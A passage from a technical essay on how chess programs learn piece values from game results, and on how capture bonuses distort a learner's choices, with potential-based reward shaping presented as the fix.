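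In a later study, Beal and Smith (1999) started from values of zero and learned a separate value for each piece on each square. The results matched simple advice from beginners' books. Smith's thesis reports related experiments in which a pawn one step from promotion was worth about three pawns on their starting squares, slightly more than a knight at the edge of the board. Learned square values scored 97% against a program that had only piece values. Random square values also scored 71% against that program, so Smith used them as a fairer opponent. The learned values scored 93% against them.

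Beal and Smith also examined the squashing function. Smith added a steepness ω, so that P = 1/(1 + e^(−ωv)), and let the program learn it along with the piece values. Runs that started at ω = 1 and ω = 0.5 converged on nearly the same steepness and the same relative piece values. This is expected because doubling ω and halving every piece value leaves all predictions unchanged. Halving a fixed ω, however, slows learning. The piece values must move twice as far in adjustments half as large, so the same learning rate needs about four times as many games.

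### KnightCap

KnightCap learned weights for many positional features as well as the pieces. Baxter and colleagues started it with a pawn at 1, a knight and a bishop at 4, a rook at 6 and a queen at 12, and set all other weights to zero. They used tanh, the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to 1, and scaled it so that a one-pawn lead gave 0.25. This corresponds to an expected score of 62.5%, again close to the K = 4 curve.

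The program played people and other programs on the Free Internet Chess Server. Its rating was about 1650 after 25 games without learning. Once Baxter and colleagues turned learning on, its rating rose to 2150, the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. A version that learned from the positions on the board instead of those at the end of the search gained only 200 points in 300 games.

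KnightCap's update ignored rises in the prediction unless the program had predicted the opponent's move. A sudden rise may mean that the opponent has blundered, and a program that learns from it will start to evaluate positions as if opponents will blunder.

Most of the 500-point gain is weak evidence about learning the value of material, because KnightCap started with good piece values. Baxter and colleagues pointed out that when all the positional weights are zero, even small changes to them can completely reorder positions with level material. Smith added that a program already plays better with random positional weights than with zeros, so early progress was easy. In another run, Baxter and colleagues started every weight at the value of a pawn. KnightCap's rating then rose from about 1250 to 1550 over more than 1,000 games.

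Baxter and colleagues preferred Internet opponents to self-play for three reasons. Chess has no dice, so a program that always picks its highest-scoring move tends to repeat much the same game against itself. Strong opponents also steer it into positions that it misjudges, which it might never find on its own. And because players on the server usually chose opponents near their own rating, KnightCap met stronger ones as it improved. To test self-play, they trained a version for 600 games against itself, and it scored 11% in a 100-game match against the version trained on the server.

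Smith objected that KnightCap's self-play had no random element, and that choosing at random among equal moves prevents repeated games. Smith's best example is Cilkchess, a grandmaster-strength program by Don Dailey at MIT. Cilkchess learned its piece values and more than 200 positional weights from self-play, and the learned version scored about 61% against the hand-tuned one. Smith accepted that a program learns more per game from expert opponents. KnightCap's result is therefore evidence against self-play without variety, and AlphaZero later added noise to its search to provide that variety.

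### NeuroChess

A weighted sum gives a knight the same value in every position, or at best one value for each square. In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, Thrun instead trained a neural network to predict the final result. The program, NeuroChess, won about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess when both searched to the same depth. NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400 games when it searched two plies and GNU-Chess searched four.

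NeuroChess learned to protect and trade material and to keep its king safe, but it played the opening badly and often brought its queen to the centre within a few moves. Thrun traced this to the training data, in which NeuroChess played out positions from grandmaster games. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so a central queen correlated with winning and the network learned to value it as an advantage in itself. Muller suspected a similar bias in the records of pawn leads. More self-play removed the error, because the program then lost games in which it exposed its queen, but the extra searching made training much slower.

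Thrun also faced a version of Samuel's problem. If a network predicts a draw in every position, its predictions agree with each other until the last move, so it makes almost no errors in a game. Samuel had dealt with the problem by fixing the value of material. Thrun still trained on the game result, but multiplied the learning rate for final positions by 20.

### Piece values recovered from AlphaZero

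AlphaZero also learned from game results without preset piece values, but on a far larger scale. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated piece values from 10,000 of its self-play games, played at about one second a move. The researchers took the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece, multiplied each difference by an adjustable weight, and passed the sum through tanh to get a prediction g. They then chose the weights that minimised (z − g)², where z is the game result. AlphaZero's value estimate is trained to minimise the same squared error, but it comes from a deep network rather than a few weights.

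The fit gave 3.05 pawns for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. The researchers warned against treating these numbers as a standard, because AlphaZero's games are less varied than human games and tend to last longer.

They repeated the procedure for versions of chess with altered rules. When pawns could also move sideways, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns, a rook 2.99 and a queen 5.92. AlphaZero often traded a knight or bishop for two pawns in these games, which is a loss of material by conventional values. A reward based on those values would have penalised good play under the new rules. AlphaZero adapted without any change to its reward because it was trained on game results.

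*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether simple formulas could predict chess concepts from the network's internal activity at different stages of training. The formulas could predict the difference in piece counts only after training, and did so more accurately from the deeper layers. This suggests that the network had learned to compute a material balance, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. Many concepts became easier to predict from about training step 32,000.

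The researchers also tried to reconstruct Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's internal activity. They looked at the 12 positions where the reconstruction most overestimated Stockfish's score for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

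*On the Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) cites two newer estimates from large collections of games, one from a machine-learning study and one from Lichess data. The paper's own values for pieces on particular squares come from Stockfish's evaluations, so they are not separate evidence from game results. All values in the table are in pawns.

| Source of the values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
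|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Smith, four-ply search | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| Smith, five-ply search | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 |
| AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Machine-learning study cited by Gupta and colleagues | 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Lichess study cited by Gupta and colleagues | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |

Every estimate puts the pieces in the same order, with the bishop slightly above the knight. The values for the queen vary most, from about 8 to 11.5 pawns.

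### Material as evidence and material as a reward

A program that learns piece values from game results will still try to win material. When its search does not reach the end of the game, it picks the move with the highest predicted score, and an extra rook raises that prediction. In a single game, it may behave just like a program that receives a reward for captures.

When chasing material loses games, each loss gives the first program a prediction error that lowers the value of the pieces it had won. In the second program, the designer has fixed the reward for a rook, so losses don't change it. Its value function may learn to predict the total return accurately, including the rewards for captures, without reducing the program's incentive to capture pieces. Samuel fixed his program's piece term in the same way, so a version with the sign reversed could only improve at giving pieces away.

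Learning from results does not guarantee correct values. The program can correct its mistakes only in positions it reaches, as KnightCap's self-play and NeuroChess's queen moves show. A weighted count also cannot correctly value a position in which giving up the queen forces checkmate, however many games the program learns from. The program has to rely on search to find the mate, while a deep network can learn to recognise at least some of these positions.

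The difference between rewarding material and rewarding results is easiest to see once a game is won. One of the chess variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* lets players capture their own pieces, and AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of its games. It usually gave up a pawn, but about 1% of these captures removed its own queen, mostly in winning positions where it didn't need the queen. A program with a reward for material would have lost nine pawns' worth of reward each time, but AlphaZero lost none because a win was worth +1 with or without the queen.

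## What a bonus for captures does to the best play

A program rewarded only for the result loses nothing by giving up its queen in a won position, as long as it still wins. If it also receives a bonus for material, losing the queen reduces its reward. A small bonus barely changes how the program plays, but a large one makes it reject winning moves to keep its pieces. Simple arithmetic gives the bonus size at which its choice changes.

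### What the payments add up to

Let Mₜ be the learner's material advantage after t plies, counted in pawns. Suppose the designer pays b for every pawn by which this advantage rises and charges b for every pawn by which it falls. The payment at each ply is then

b(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ)

Without discounting, a game of n plies brings in

b(M₁ − M₀) + b(M₂ − M₁) + … + b(Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁)

Every count between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and b(Mₙ − M₀) remains. Chess begins with level material, which makes M₀ zero. Adding the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1, gives the whole return:

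G = z + bMₙ

The learner therefore maximises the result plus b times the final material advantage. Winning a rook and later losing one adds nothing overall. Ending the game a rook ahead adds 5b, even though the extra rook doesn't count towards the result under the rules of chess. Rewards already received don't depend on the learner's next move, so only the result and the final material advantage affect its choice.

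### A winning queen sacrifice

Suppose a learner can sacrifice its queen for an attack that wins 90% of the time and loses otherwise. Either way, the game ends with the learner nine pawns down. It can instead play a safe line that wins 60% of the time, loses otherwise, and ends with the learner three pawns up. The expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the sacrifice and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the safe line. With the bonus, the returns are

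sacrifice: 0.8 − 9b

safe line: 0.2 + 3b

They are equal when 12b = 0.6, so the learner switches to the worse line once b exceeds 0.05.

| Bonus per pawn | Return from the sacrifice | Return from the safe line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

Suppose one line of play is better than another by d in expected result but worse by m pawns in expected final material. If the bonus is b per pawn, the learner chooses the second line when b exceeds d/m.

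A bonus of 0.05 is well below the value of a pawn. On the K = 4 curve, the first pawn of advantage adds 14 percentage points to the expected score, or 0.28 on a scale from −1 to +1. If a designer sets the bonus per pawn to this measured value, it is more than five times the threshold. This mistakenly counts the pawn twice, because z already includes whatever the pawn contributes to winning, and the bonus is added even in games where the pawn contributed nothing.

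More training does not correct the choice, because the safe line has the higher return whenever b is above 0.05. By contrast, some programs use material only to judge the positions where their search stops. Shannon expected such a program to "readily sacrifice a queen" whenever its search reached the resulting gain or checkmate. Searching further lets that program find more sound sacrifices, but it can't remove a bonus from the learner's objective.

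The example is extreme because the learner never regains the lost material. In a long game, the winner usually captures more pieces or promotes a pawn before giving checkmate, which raises its final material count. The bonus therefore discourages sacrifices most when they lead directly to checkmate.

### The same choice on the calibrated scale

A designer can try to limit the damage by converting material into an expected score W, using the logistic curve with K = 4, and rewarding changes in 2W − 1. This quantity runs from −1 to +1, like the result, and is zero when material is level. If the designer multiplies each change by a weight w, the rewards add up to w times the final value of 2W − 1.

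A side that is nine pawns down has an expected score of 0.6% on the curve, which gives −0.989. A side that is three pawns up has 84.9%, which gives +0.698. The returns become

sacrifice: 0.8 − 0.989w

safe line: 0.2 + 0.698w

The learner now switches when w exceeds 0.6/1.687, or about 0.36. At that weight, the first pawn of advantage earns 0.36 × 0.28, or about 0.10, compared with 0.05 at the switching point under the plain bonus. The calibrated scale thus lets the designer reward the first pawn about twice as much before the learner rejects this sacrifice. The difference arises because the curve is flat at its ends. Going from three pawns behind to nine behind reduces the reward by 6b under the plain bonus, which is six times what the first pawn earns. On the calibrated scale, the reduction is only about as large as what the first pawn earns.

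The calibrated scale has no such advantage when the final counts are close to level. If one line ends a pawn down and the other a pawn up, the bonus differs between the lines by exactly twice the value of the first pawn on both scales, so the best play switches at the same pawn value on either one.

Calibration also describes the average position with a given lead, and the position after a sound sacrifice is far from average. The curve puts the winning chances of a side without its queen near zero, but the attack in the example wins nine games in ten. The learner receives nearly the full penalty for its missing queen even after it wins.

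### How small a bonus is safe

Each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. Leaving promotion aside, the final advantage must lie between −39 and +39. A certain win is then worth at least 1 − 39b, and a certain draw is worth at most 39b. The win is worth more whenever

1 − 39b > 39b, or b < 1/78 ≈ 0.0128

The same limit makes a guaranteed draw better than a guaranteed loss. It is slightly stricter than necessary, because a bare king cannot give checkmate. Promotion lowers the limit considerably. A side that promoted all eight pawns to queens and lost nothing would have 103 points, and the limit would fall to 1/206, or about 0.005. Shannon's king value of 200 pawns corresponds to b = 0.005, which is almost the same.

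This guarantee would be enough for a perfect player. Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, so, as Shannon pointed out, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. A perfect player would know which, so it would compare only results it was sure of, and with b below the limit it would never give up a win to keep its pieces.

An actual learner compares probabilities, so any positive bonus can reverse a close choice. At b = 0.01, the 12-pawn gap between the sacrifice and the safe line is worth 0.12, or 6 percentage points of winning chances when no game is drawn. If the sacrifice won 65% of the time instead of 90%, its return would be 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, less than the 0.23 for the safe line, which wins 60%. A smaller b narrows the range of affected choices but does not eliminate it. The distortion disappears if b = 0 or if the designer subtracts the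 accumulated bonus when the game ends, which is the basis of the correction in potential-based shaping.

A small bonus limits the total loss in playing strength. Against a fixed opponent, the policy with the highest return can win less often than the best possible policy only if it makes up the difference in material, which is worth at most 78b. At b = 0.001, that policy gives up at most 0.078 in expected result, or about 4 percentage points of winning chances. The actual loss should be much smaller, since two good policies will rarely differ by 78 pawns in average final material. But a bonus this small is also a weak learning signal, because winning a pawn changes the return by only 0.001, while winning the game instead of losing it changes the return by 2.

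Even a safe bonus changes how the learner finishes a won game. At b = 0.01, capturing an undefended rook earns 0.05. A learner that can give checkmate now does better to take the rook first, as long as the delay carries less than a 5% risk of turning the win into a draw. Promoting an extra pawn to a queen earns 0.08 and justifies a larger risk. Without discounting, the delay itself doesn't reduce the reward.

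Some designers have set intermediate rewards far above limits of this kind. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned a team video game through self-play. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the other's main building. A win gave each hero a reward of 5, while destroying one of the enemy's barracks gave each hero 6. The program nevertheless reached superhuman strength. Destroying barracks weakens the enemy and usually helps a team win, so a reward of this size need not lead to bad play. But with a reward this large, the rewards alone cannot guarantee that the program prefers winning, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantees of potential-based shaping do not apply to its rewards.

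### Rewarding captures but not losses

The bonus described so far penalizes the learner for every piece it loses. A simpler rule ignores losses and gives each player b times the value of every piece it captures. After an even trade of queens, White and Black have each gained 9b, though neither is closer to winning.

At b = 0.05, two players that capture everything except the kings draw the game and collect 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 each. If they instead play for a win and each capture 20 points of material, the winner receives 2 and the loser 0, for an average of 1. Two equal players therefore expect more from clearing the board than from trying to win.

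Chess with a reward only for the result is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. AlphaZero-type programs rely on this when they estimate one value for a position and reverse its sign to get the opponent's. If a capture rewards the capturing player without penalizing the other, both players may value the same position highly. A search that reverses the sign will then wrongly predict that the opponent will avoid trades the opponent wants.

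Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much such a change can matter. They trained two separate networks to play the video game Pong against each other, using only the screen image and a reward whenever the ball went out of play. Under the usual rule, the player who scored received +1 and the other received −1. Both networks learned to return the ball, win points and serve quickly.

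Both players then received −1 whenever either missed the ball. The networks learned to keep it in play as long as possible by hitting it straight across the screen without touching the walls. In some rallies, both paddles settled at the top edge and passed the ball back and forth. The networks also delayed serving, since play could only bring them penalties. Only the reward had changed, not the rules of movement or the learning method, so it accounts for the cooperation. But the new rule gave both players identical rewards, whereas players rewarded for captures still compete to win. The experiment shows that learners can find such cooperation, but it does not measure how strongly a capture bonus would encourage it.

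The remedy is to subtract the opponent's bonus from each player's own. White then receives b times the value of what it captures minus b times the value of what Black captures. Except for promotions, this equals b times the change in White's material advantage. An even trade gives neither player a net bonus, and the rewards again sum to zero. The sacrifice problem remains because the return is again z + bMₙ.

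OpenAI Five needed the same correction. OpenAI (2018) subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward to stop the teams from finding "positive-sum situations". In *Dota Reward Function*, dfarhi (2018) notes that the subtraction also turns a reward for destroying a tower into a reward for defending one, because the defenders avoid having the attackers' reward subtracted from theirs.

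A zero-sum reward can still depend on more than the final position. OpenAI Five's heroes received a reward of 0.006 for each unit of gold they gained, with no deduction when they lost or spent it. A deduction for spending would have penalised them for buying equipment. Their total reward from gold therefore depended on all the gold they had earned during the game rather than the amount they held at the end. Subtracting the other team's average reward made the rewards sum to zero, but the intermediate rewards still did not cancel as they do for material advantage.

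### Early gains and later losses

Discounting breaks that cancellation in chess too. Suppose the learner wins a pawn now and loses a knight 20 plies later as a result. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to −2b. With γ = 0.9 per ply, the knight's loss counts for only 3 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.36 pawns, so the total is +0.64b and the bonus favours a plan that loses material.

| Discount factor per ply | Net payment, in units of b | Delay up to which the knight's loss outweighs the pawn |
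|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | any delay |
| 0.99 | −1.45 | 109 plies |
| 0.95 | −0.08 | 21 plies |
| 0.9 | +0.64 | 10 plies |

Collecting the terms for each count shows where the extra payment comes from. In a game that starts level, the discounted bonus is

b[(1 − γ)(M₁ + γM₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Mₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹Mₙ]

With γ = 1, the first part is zero, leaving bMₙ. With γ below 1, the learner also receives a small reward for every ply it spends ahead in material, and earlier plies count for more. In the example, holding the extra pawn for 20 plies adds 0.88b, and being two pawns down from then on subtracts 0.24b.

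Discounting also reduces the value of the game's result relative to the bonus. Suppose the learner in the queen example immediately loses its queen or wins its three pawns, and the game ends 40 plies later. The switching point falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × γ⁴⁰, which is 0.033 with γ = 0.99 and 0.0007 with γ = 0.9. Even a bonus below the limit of 1/78 can then outweigh a certain win, if the win is far enough in the future.

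In Dota 2, discounting greatly reduced the value of a win as seen from the start of a game. Over one training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the time in which a future reward loses half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes. An average game lasts 45 minutes, or nine of the longer half-lives, so at the start of the game a reward at the end counts for about 1/512 of its full value. In dfarhi's reward list, a win was worth 10 in total, and a separate time factor reduced this to about 1 by the 45th minute. At the start of the game, the win therefore added about 0.002 to a hero's return, roughly as much as one unit of experience.

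OpenAI observed that its program would give up gold to group its heroes and attack towers, and took this as evidence of long-term planning. Destroying towers also earned rewards, so the behaviour shows that the program could pass up a small early reward for a larger later one, but not that it was planning for the win itself.

The time factor had another purpose, which was to keep learning from neglecting the opening. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so most of the reward came near the end. The designers therefore multiplied rewards by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the final version exempted the reward for winning. The factor still makes an early gain worth more than an equal later loss. A team that destroys an outer tower after 10 minutes receives 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35 for each hero. If it then loses its own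 outer tower after 20 minutes, the penalty is 2.25 × 0.36 = 0.81, so it gains 0.54 for each hero from an even trade, before any discounting.

### Counting in the middle of an exchange

When White takes Black's queen and Black immediately takes White's, the plain bonus adds 9b to White's reward and then subtracts 9b. Without discounting, the two cancel. White's brief nine-pawn lead does harm only if the learner counts the addition but not the subtraction, for example because training cuts the game off between the two captures.

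Discounting gives a small net bonus to the side that captures first in an even trade. If White starts a queen trade with γ = 0.9, White gains 9b for the capture and loses 8.1b when Black recaptures. The net bonus is 0.9b, nearly as much as for winning a pawn. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.09b.

A material count can also miss a loss that is about to happen. *TDDE19* (Lothian, Nagy and colleagues, 2022), a student project report on chess programs, gives the example of a queen that the opponent can capture on the next move. The count still includes the queen at full value.

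Chess programs avoid both errors by searching through pending captures before they count material, a method called quiescence search. In 1950, Shannon proposed a rough test for unsettled positions. A position was unsettled if a piece was under attack by a less valuable piece, if a piece had more attackers than defenders, or if a player could give check on a square the opponent controlled. The program would follow each line for at least two moves and stop at the first settled position, or after about ten moves if it found none.

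Lothian and colleagues used a simpler rule in their conventional search program, treating a position as unstable if any capture or promotion was possible on the next move. This rule makes the program follow many captures that no sensible player would make, and it ignores quiet threats. They note that the program, which searched about four moves ahead, could still miss a checkmate on the fifth. They also trained a separate learning program on material, and it took pieces greedily.

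A designer can apply the same idea to the bonus by waiting until the position is quiet and then rewarding the change in material since the last quiet position. An even queen trade then brings no reward, even with discounting, because the learner gets no reward between the two captures. Without discounting, waiting changes only when the rewards arrive, and their total is still b times the final material. The queen sacrifice still looks just as bad, because the learner is nine pawns down once the opponent has taken the queen and the captures have stopped, even though it has a 90% chance of winning.

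## Shaping rewards that leave the best play unchanged

The bonus in the queen-sacrifice example distorts the choice because the learner's total reward includes b times its final material advantage. If the designer subtracts that amount on the last move, the material bonuses cancel and the total depends only on the result. The same correction works for any score the designer assigns to positions, even one that predicts the result poorly.

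### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered one learner in a Markov decision process. In such a process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the learner's action. Chess against an opponent with a fixed policy fits this description, provided the state includes castling rights and earlier repetitions as well as the pieces. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this payment to the ordinary reward for moving from s to s′:

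F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this method, called potential-based shaping, γ must be the learner's own discount factor. A policy is then optimal with the added rewards if and only if it is optimal without them.

If γ is below 1, the potentials must be bounded. Klassen's (2016) presentation of the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives stricter conditions for γ = 1: every policy must eventually reach an end state from which no further rewards follow, and that state's potential must be zero. Chess meets the first of these conditions if the program enforces the rules that end long or repetitive games as draws. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

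The proof consists of adding up the payments in one game. If the game passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted payments are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁))

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the final potential is set to zero, the shaping rewards add only −Φ(s₀) to the return. The learner has no influence over the starting position, so this term is the same in every game, whether the learner wins or loses and however many pieces it captures. The expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount.

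This shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. A policy whose expected result is 0.05 below the best stays 0.05 below it, so a learner that gets close to the optimum under the shaped reward is equally close under the original reward. From a position s in the middle of a game, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s) whichever move is played, so the ranking of moves in each position is also unchanged.

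### Why other added rewards carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. They did this by constructing an environment in which the reward leads to a suboptimal policy.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives a version with three states. A learner can go from A to the final state C directly or through B. With a potential that is zero at C, both routes add −Φ(A). Suppose some other added reward gives 0.10 more for the detour, perhaps because it includes a capture. If the true reward is 0.05 for the direct route and zero for the detour, the direct route is better by 0.05, but the added reward makes the detour look better by 0.05. The same construction works for any difference in added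 reward between the routes, with the true reward set to half that difference.

A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule out such a case, but a chess programmer knows the rules, so the converse does not prove that a particular bonus changes the best play in chess. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against treating the converse as such proof, since other kinds of shaping can be safe when the environment has additional structure. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

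The small material bonus from the previous section is a partial example of a reward that leaves the best play unchanged, since below about 0.005 per pawn it never makes a perfect player give up a forced win. For an imperfect learner, checking that a bonus is harmless requires knowing the true values of the competing moves, which the learner is still being trained to estimate. Potential-based shaping leaves the best play unchanged without requiring that knowledge.

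### Taking the material back

For material, the designer sets Φ = bM while the game is in progress and Φ = 0 once it is over. Without discounting, the shaping reward for every move before the last is b(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ), the same as under the plain bonus. For the last move it is −bMₙ₋₁, even if that move changes the material balance. A learner that is three pawns ahead before the last move receives −3b, and one that is nine pawns behind receives 9b. Chess starts with level material, so the shaping rewards add up to zero and the return is z.

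In the queen-sacrifice example, a bonus of 0.10 per pawn made the learner choose the worse line. With the same b and a final potential of zero, the expected returns are as follows, assuming that the material has settled before the last move:

| | Sacrifice | Safe line |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Material payments before the last move | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Material payment on the last move | +0.90 | −0.30 |
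| Expected return | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The sacrifice is ahead by 0.60, as it should be, and it would be ahead by 0.60 for any other value of b.

Leaving out the shaping reward on the last move does not have the same effect, because bMₙ₋₁ stays in the return, and that is almost the original bonus. Grześ had proposed this fix in earlier work, but *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains that it fails because the differences in potential just before the end remain even though the final shaping reward is zero.

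Grześ also shows that a learner can choose the wrong ending when end states keep their potentials. In one example, the learner can finish in a state with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards, apart from a shared term, are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner chooses the state with no true reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. The same mistake is easy to make in chess, where games can end with different amounts of material on the board.

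When rewards are discounted, the shaping reward must also include the factor γ. In the earlier example, a learner with γ = 0.9 wins a pawn and loses a knight 20 plies later, and the plain bonus adds up to +0.64b. Under potential-based shaping, the learner receives 0.9b for winning the pawn and −0.1b for each ply it stays a pawn ahead. It then receives −2.8b for losing the knight, because the potential falls from b to −2b. After the loss, the discounted total is −0.22b, so the exchange no longer looks favorable. While the learner remains two pawns behind, it receives 0.2b per ply, followed by 2b at the end of the game, which brings the discounted total for the whole game to zero.

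### Choosing the potential

Any potential leaves the best play unchanged, but some make it easier to find. Ng and colleagues suggested using the true value function V, the expected return under optimal play. With shaping, the value of a position becomes V(s) − Φ(s), which is zero everywhere if Φ = V. A learner whose estimates start at zero is then correct from the beginning. The best moves bring an expected reward of zero, and a mistake brings an immediate expected loss equal to the resulting drop in expected return.

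The designer doesn't have V, or there would be no need to train a program, but can try to approximate it. The calibrated scale 2W − 1 ranges from −1 to +1 like V, unlike a raw count. The table compares the calibrated scale for K = 4 with a raw count at 0.28 per pawn, so that both give the first pawn the same value. The last two columns show the total reward for the checkmating move, which is 1 minus the potential just before it.

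| Lead in pawns | Potential, raw count | Potential, calibrated | Reward for mate, raw count | Reward for mate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 2.52 | 0.99 | −1.52 | 0.01 |
| −9 | −2.52 | −0.99 | 3.52 | 1.99 |

With the raw count, a learner that gives checkmate while five pawns ahead receives a negative reward for its winning move. Its return for the whole game is still 1, because it collected 1.40 earlier, but early in training it may learn to avoid the last step before it learns that the step is unavoidable. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives a limit that prevents this. If the learner's estimates start at zero, the potential just before a goal must be smaller than the reward for reaching the goal. The calibrated scale always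 meets this limit, but for a side that is a queen ahead, a raw count meets it only if b is below 1/9.

The calibrated curve still only approximates V. It describes games between engines, but a program that plays random moves will often fail to win with an extra queen. It also depends only on the material count, so after the queen sacrifice it gives −0.99 to a position whose true expected result is 0.80. The theorem ensures that this error does not change which line is best, but the learner has to discover that the position is good despite its low potential.

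### Shaping as a starting belief

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed exactly what the potential contributes for a common family of learners. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the return from making a particular move in a particular position. After every move, it shifts the relevant entry by a fraction α of the error

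r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and the maximum runs over the moves available in the next position.

Wiewiora compared two learners that store their value estimates in tables. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but each of its starting values is higher than the first learner's by the potential Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their tables throughout training, because both learners' errors include γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This term comes from the shaping reward in the first learner and from the potentials included in the estimates for s′ and s in the second.

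Suppose α is 0.1 and two learners, one shaped and one unshaped, are each a pawn ahead, in a position with a potential of 0.28. Both make a move that loses at once. The shaped learner's estimate starts at 0. It receives −1 for the loss and −0.28 from shaping, so its error is −1.28 and its estimate falls to −0.128. The unshaped learner's estimate starts at 0.28. It receives only the −1, so its error is also −1.28 and its estimate falls to 0.152. The two estimates are still 0.28 apart. Since this gap is the same for every move in a position, both learners choose the same moves, as long as their choices depend only on differences between Q-values. This is true of the usual methods, such as taking the best-rated move except for an occasional random one.

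A potential therefore acts like a prior belief. With a material potential, the learner starts out as if an extra pawn were worth 0.28, and the results of its games then correct that belief, whereas they cannot correct a bonus that the learner keeps. Sutton and Barto objected to rewarding captures but recommended putting a designer's knowledge into the initial value function. Potential-based shaping does exactly that for a Q-learner with a table.

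The equivalence also explains how shaping can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, a learner may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem before it first reaches a goal. A greedy learner with a material potential rates the position after a queen sacrifice very low, so it may not try the sacrifice often enough to learn that the move wins.

Bahrpeyma cautions that Wiewiora's result does not automatically extend to neural networks or to every learning rule, but the effect is easy to work out for an AlphaZero-type program without discounting. The return still to come from position s is z − Φ(s), so the network's value output v would have to learn that quantity. When the search reaches a position x, it adds the shaping rewards along the way, Φ(x) − Φ(s), to v(x). It therefore ranks moves by Φ(x) + v(x), the potential plus a learned correction.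 While the network is untrained and its outputs are near zero, the search would follow material alone, and training would gradually replace that evaluation.

Shaping helps this program by improving its early searches, which leads to better games, and by supplying whatever part of the value the network no longer has to learn. It does not make the training targets less noisy. Φ(s) is constant for any given position, so the target z − Φ(s) varies from game to game exactly as much as z does.

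### Two players

The theorem covers a learner whose opponent never changes, so the best reply to any fixed opponent is the same with and without shaping. In self-play both sides keep changing, and the natural target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged. They hold every policy but one fixed, which leaves a one-learner problem for the remaining player. Shaping shifts the return of each of that player's policies by the same constant, so a best reply remains a best reply. The same argument applies to every player, so the equilibria stay the same. Lu and colleagues proved this independently, allowing each player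 its own potential, and also proved that any other form of shaping changes the equilibria of at least one game.

Giving each player a separate potential preserves the equilibria, but an AlphaZero-type search also requires the two players' values to be opposites in every position. This holds if Black's potential is always minus White's. A material advantage meets the condition automatically, and so does 2W − 1, because the curve gives the two sides expected scores that add up to 1. If each player's potential were instead the value of the pieces it had captured, both players would lose their accumulated reward for captures at the end of the game, so they would no longer benefit from clearing the board. But their values in the middle of the game would not be opposites, and the search would compute them incorrectly.

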